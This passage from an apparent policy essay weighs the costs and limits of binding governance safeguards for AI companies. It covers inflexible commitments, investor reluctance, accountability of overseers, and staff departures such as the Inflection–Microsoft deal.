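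Commitments are hard to preserve in insolvency because insolvency law is designed to repay creditors, who had no part in the company's promises. The best protection for sensitive data is to hold less of it before the company gets into financial trouble.

### What durable rules can cost

A rule that nobody can change may preserve a mistake. DeepMind promised never to connect patient data with Google services. If a contract had made that promise permanent, the Royal Free could not have moved Streams to Google Cloud, even though DeepMind's own reviewers had considered a Google cloud service very secure. Tallarita objects more broadly, calling a "contractual straitjacket" a non-starter. He thinks that a company bound by too many fixed limits cannot compete in a fast-moving field, and that courts might refuse to enforce some of those limits.

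This is a good argument against trying to settle every decision in advance, but a weaker one against rules about who must agree to a change. The model clause above only prevents DeepMind and Alphabet from closing the panel by themselves, and does not require it to exist for ever. An expiry date with an option to extend, as in the Fitbit commitments, is another way to limit the damage from a bad rule.

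Strong safeguards may also deter investors. Collective Intelligence Project researchers report that investors are generally wary of companies under a purpose trust, which could be a serious burden for a start-up. Anthropic's share sale suggests that the problem shrinks as a company succeeds, because investors bought shares that gave them almost no control. But a company usually needs money long before it can sell shares on those terms. Lévesque attributes much of the pressure on AI companies' missions to the rising cost of training and running their systems. Founders may therefore keep the safeguards that restrict investors least and give up the ones that would matter in a conflict over profit.

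Safeguards that protect a company from its investors can also protect its managers from accountability. Levillain (2025) points to misuse and management misbehaviour in cooperatives, mutuals and foundation-owned companies, which people had thought safe because of who owned them. The controlling vote of Anthropic's founders carries this risk. An overseer can also become lazy or partisan if nobody can remove its members. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a central organisation could oversee the boards of several companies, but somebody would have to oversee that organisation. Dividing the powers seems more practical, so that the body with the veto does not also choose its members' successors and an attorney general can sue if that body neglects its purpose.

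The hardest limit on these safeguards is that researchers can leave the company that made the commitments, and a successor clause can't stop them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally voids agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

A contract or golden share could still restrict the payment that often accompanies such a move, such as the licence fee that Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection. A clause could treat a deal as a change of control if a company licensed its main models to an employer that hired more than half its technical staff within six months. Under such a clause, Inflection would have needed an outsider's consent before it took the payment. But the outsider would have had a strong reason to agree, because the staff could have gone to Microsoft even if the outsider refused, leaving Inflection and its investors with less money.
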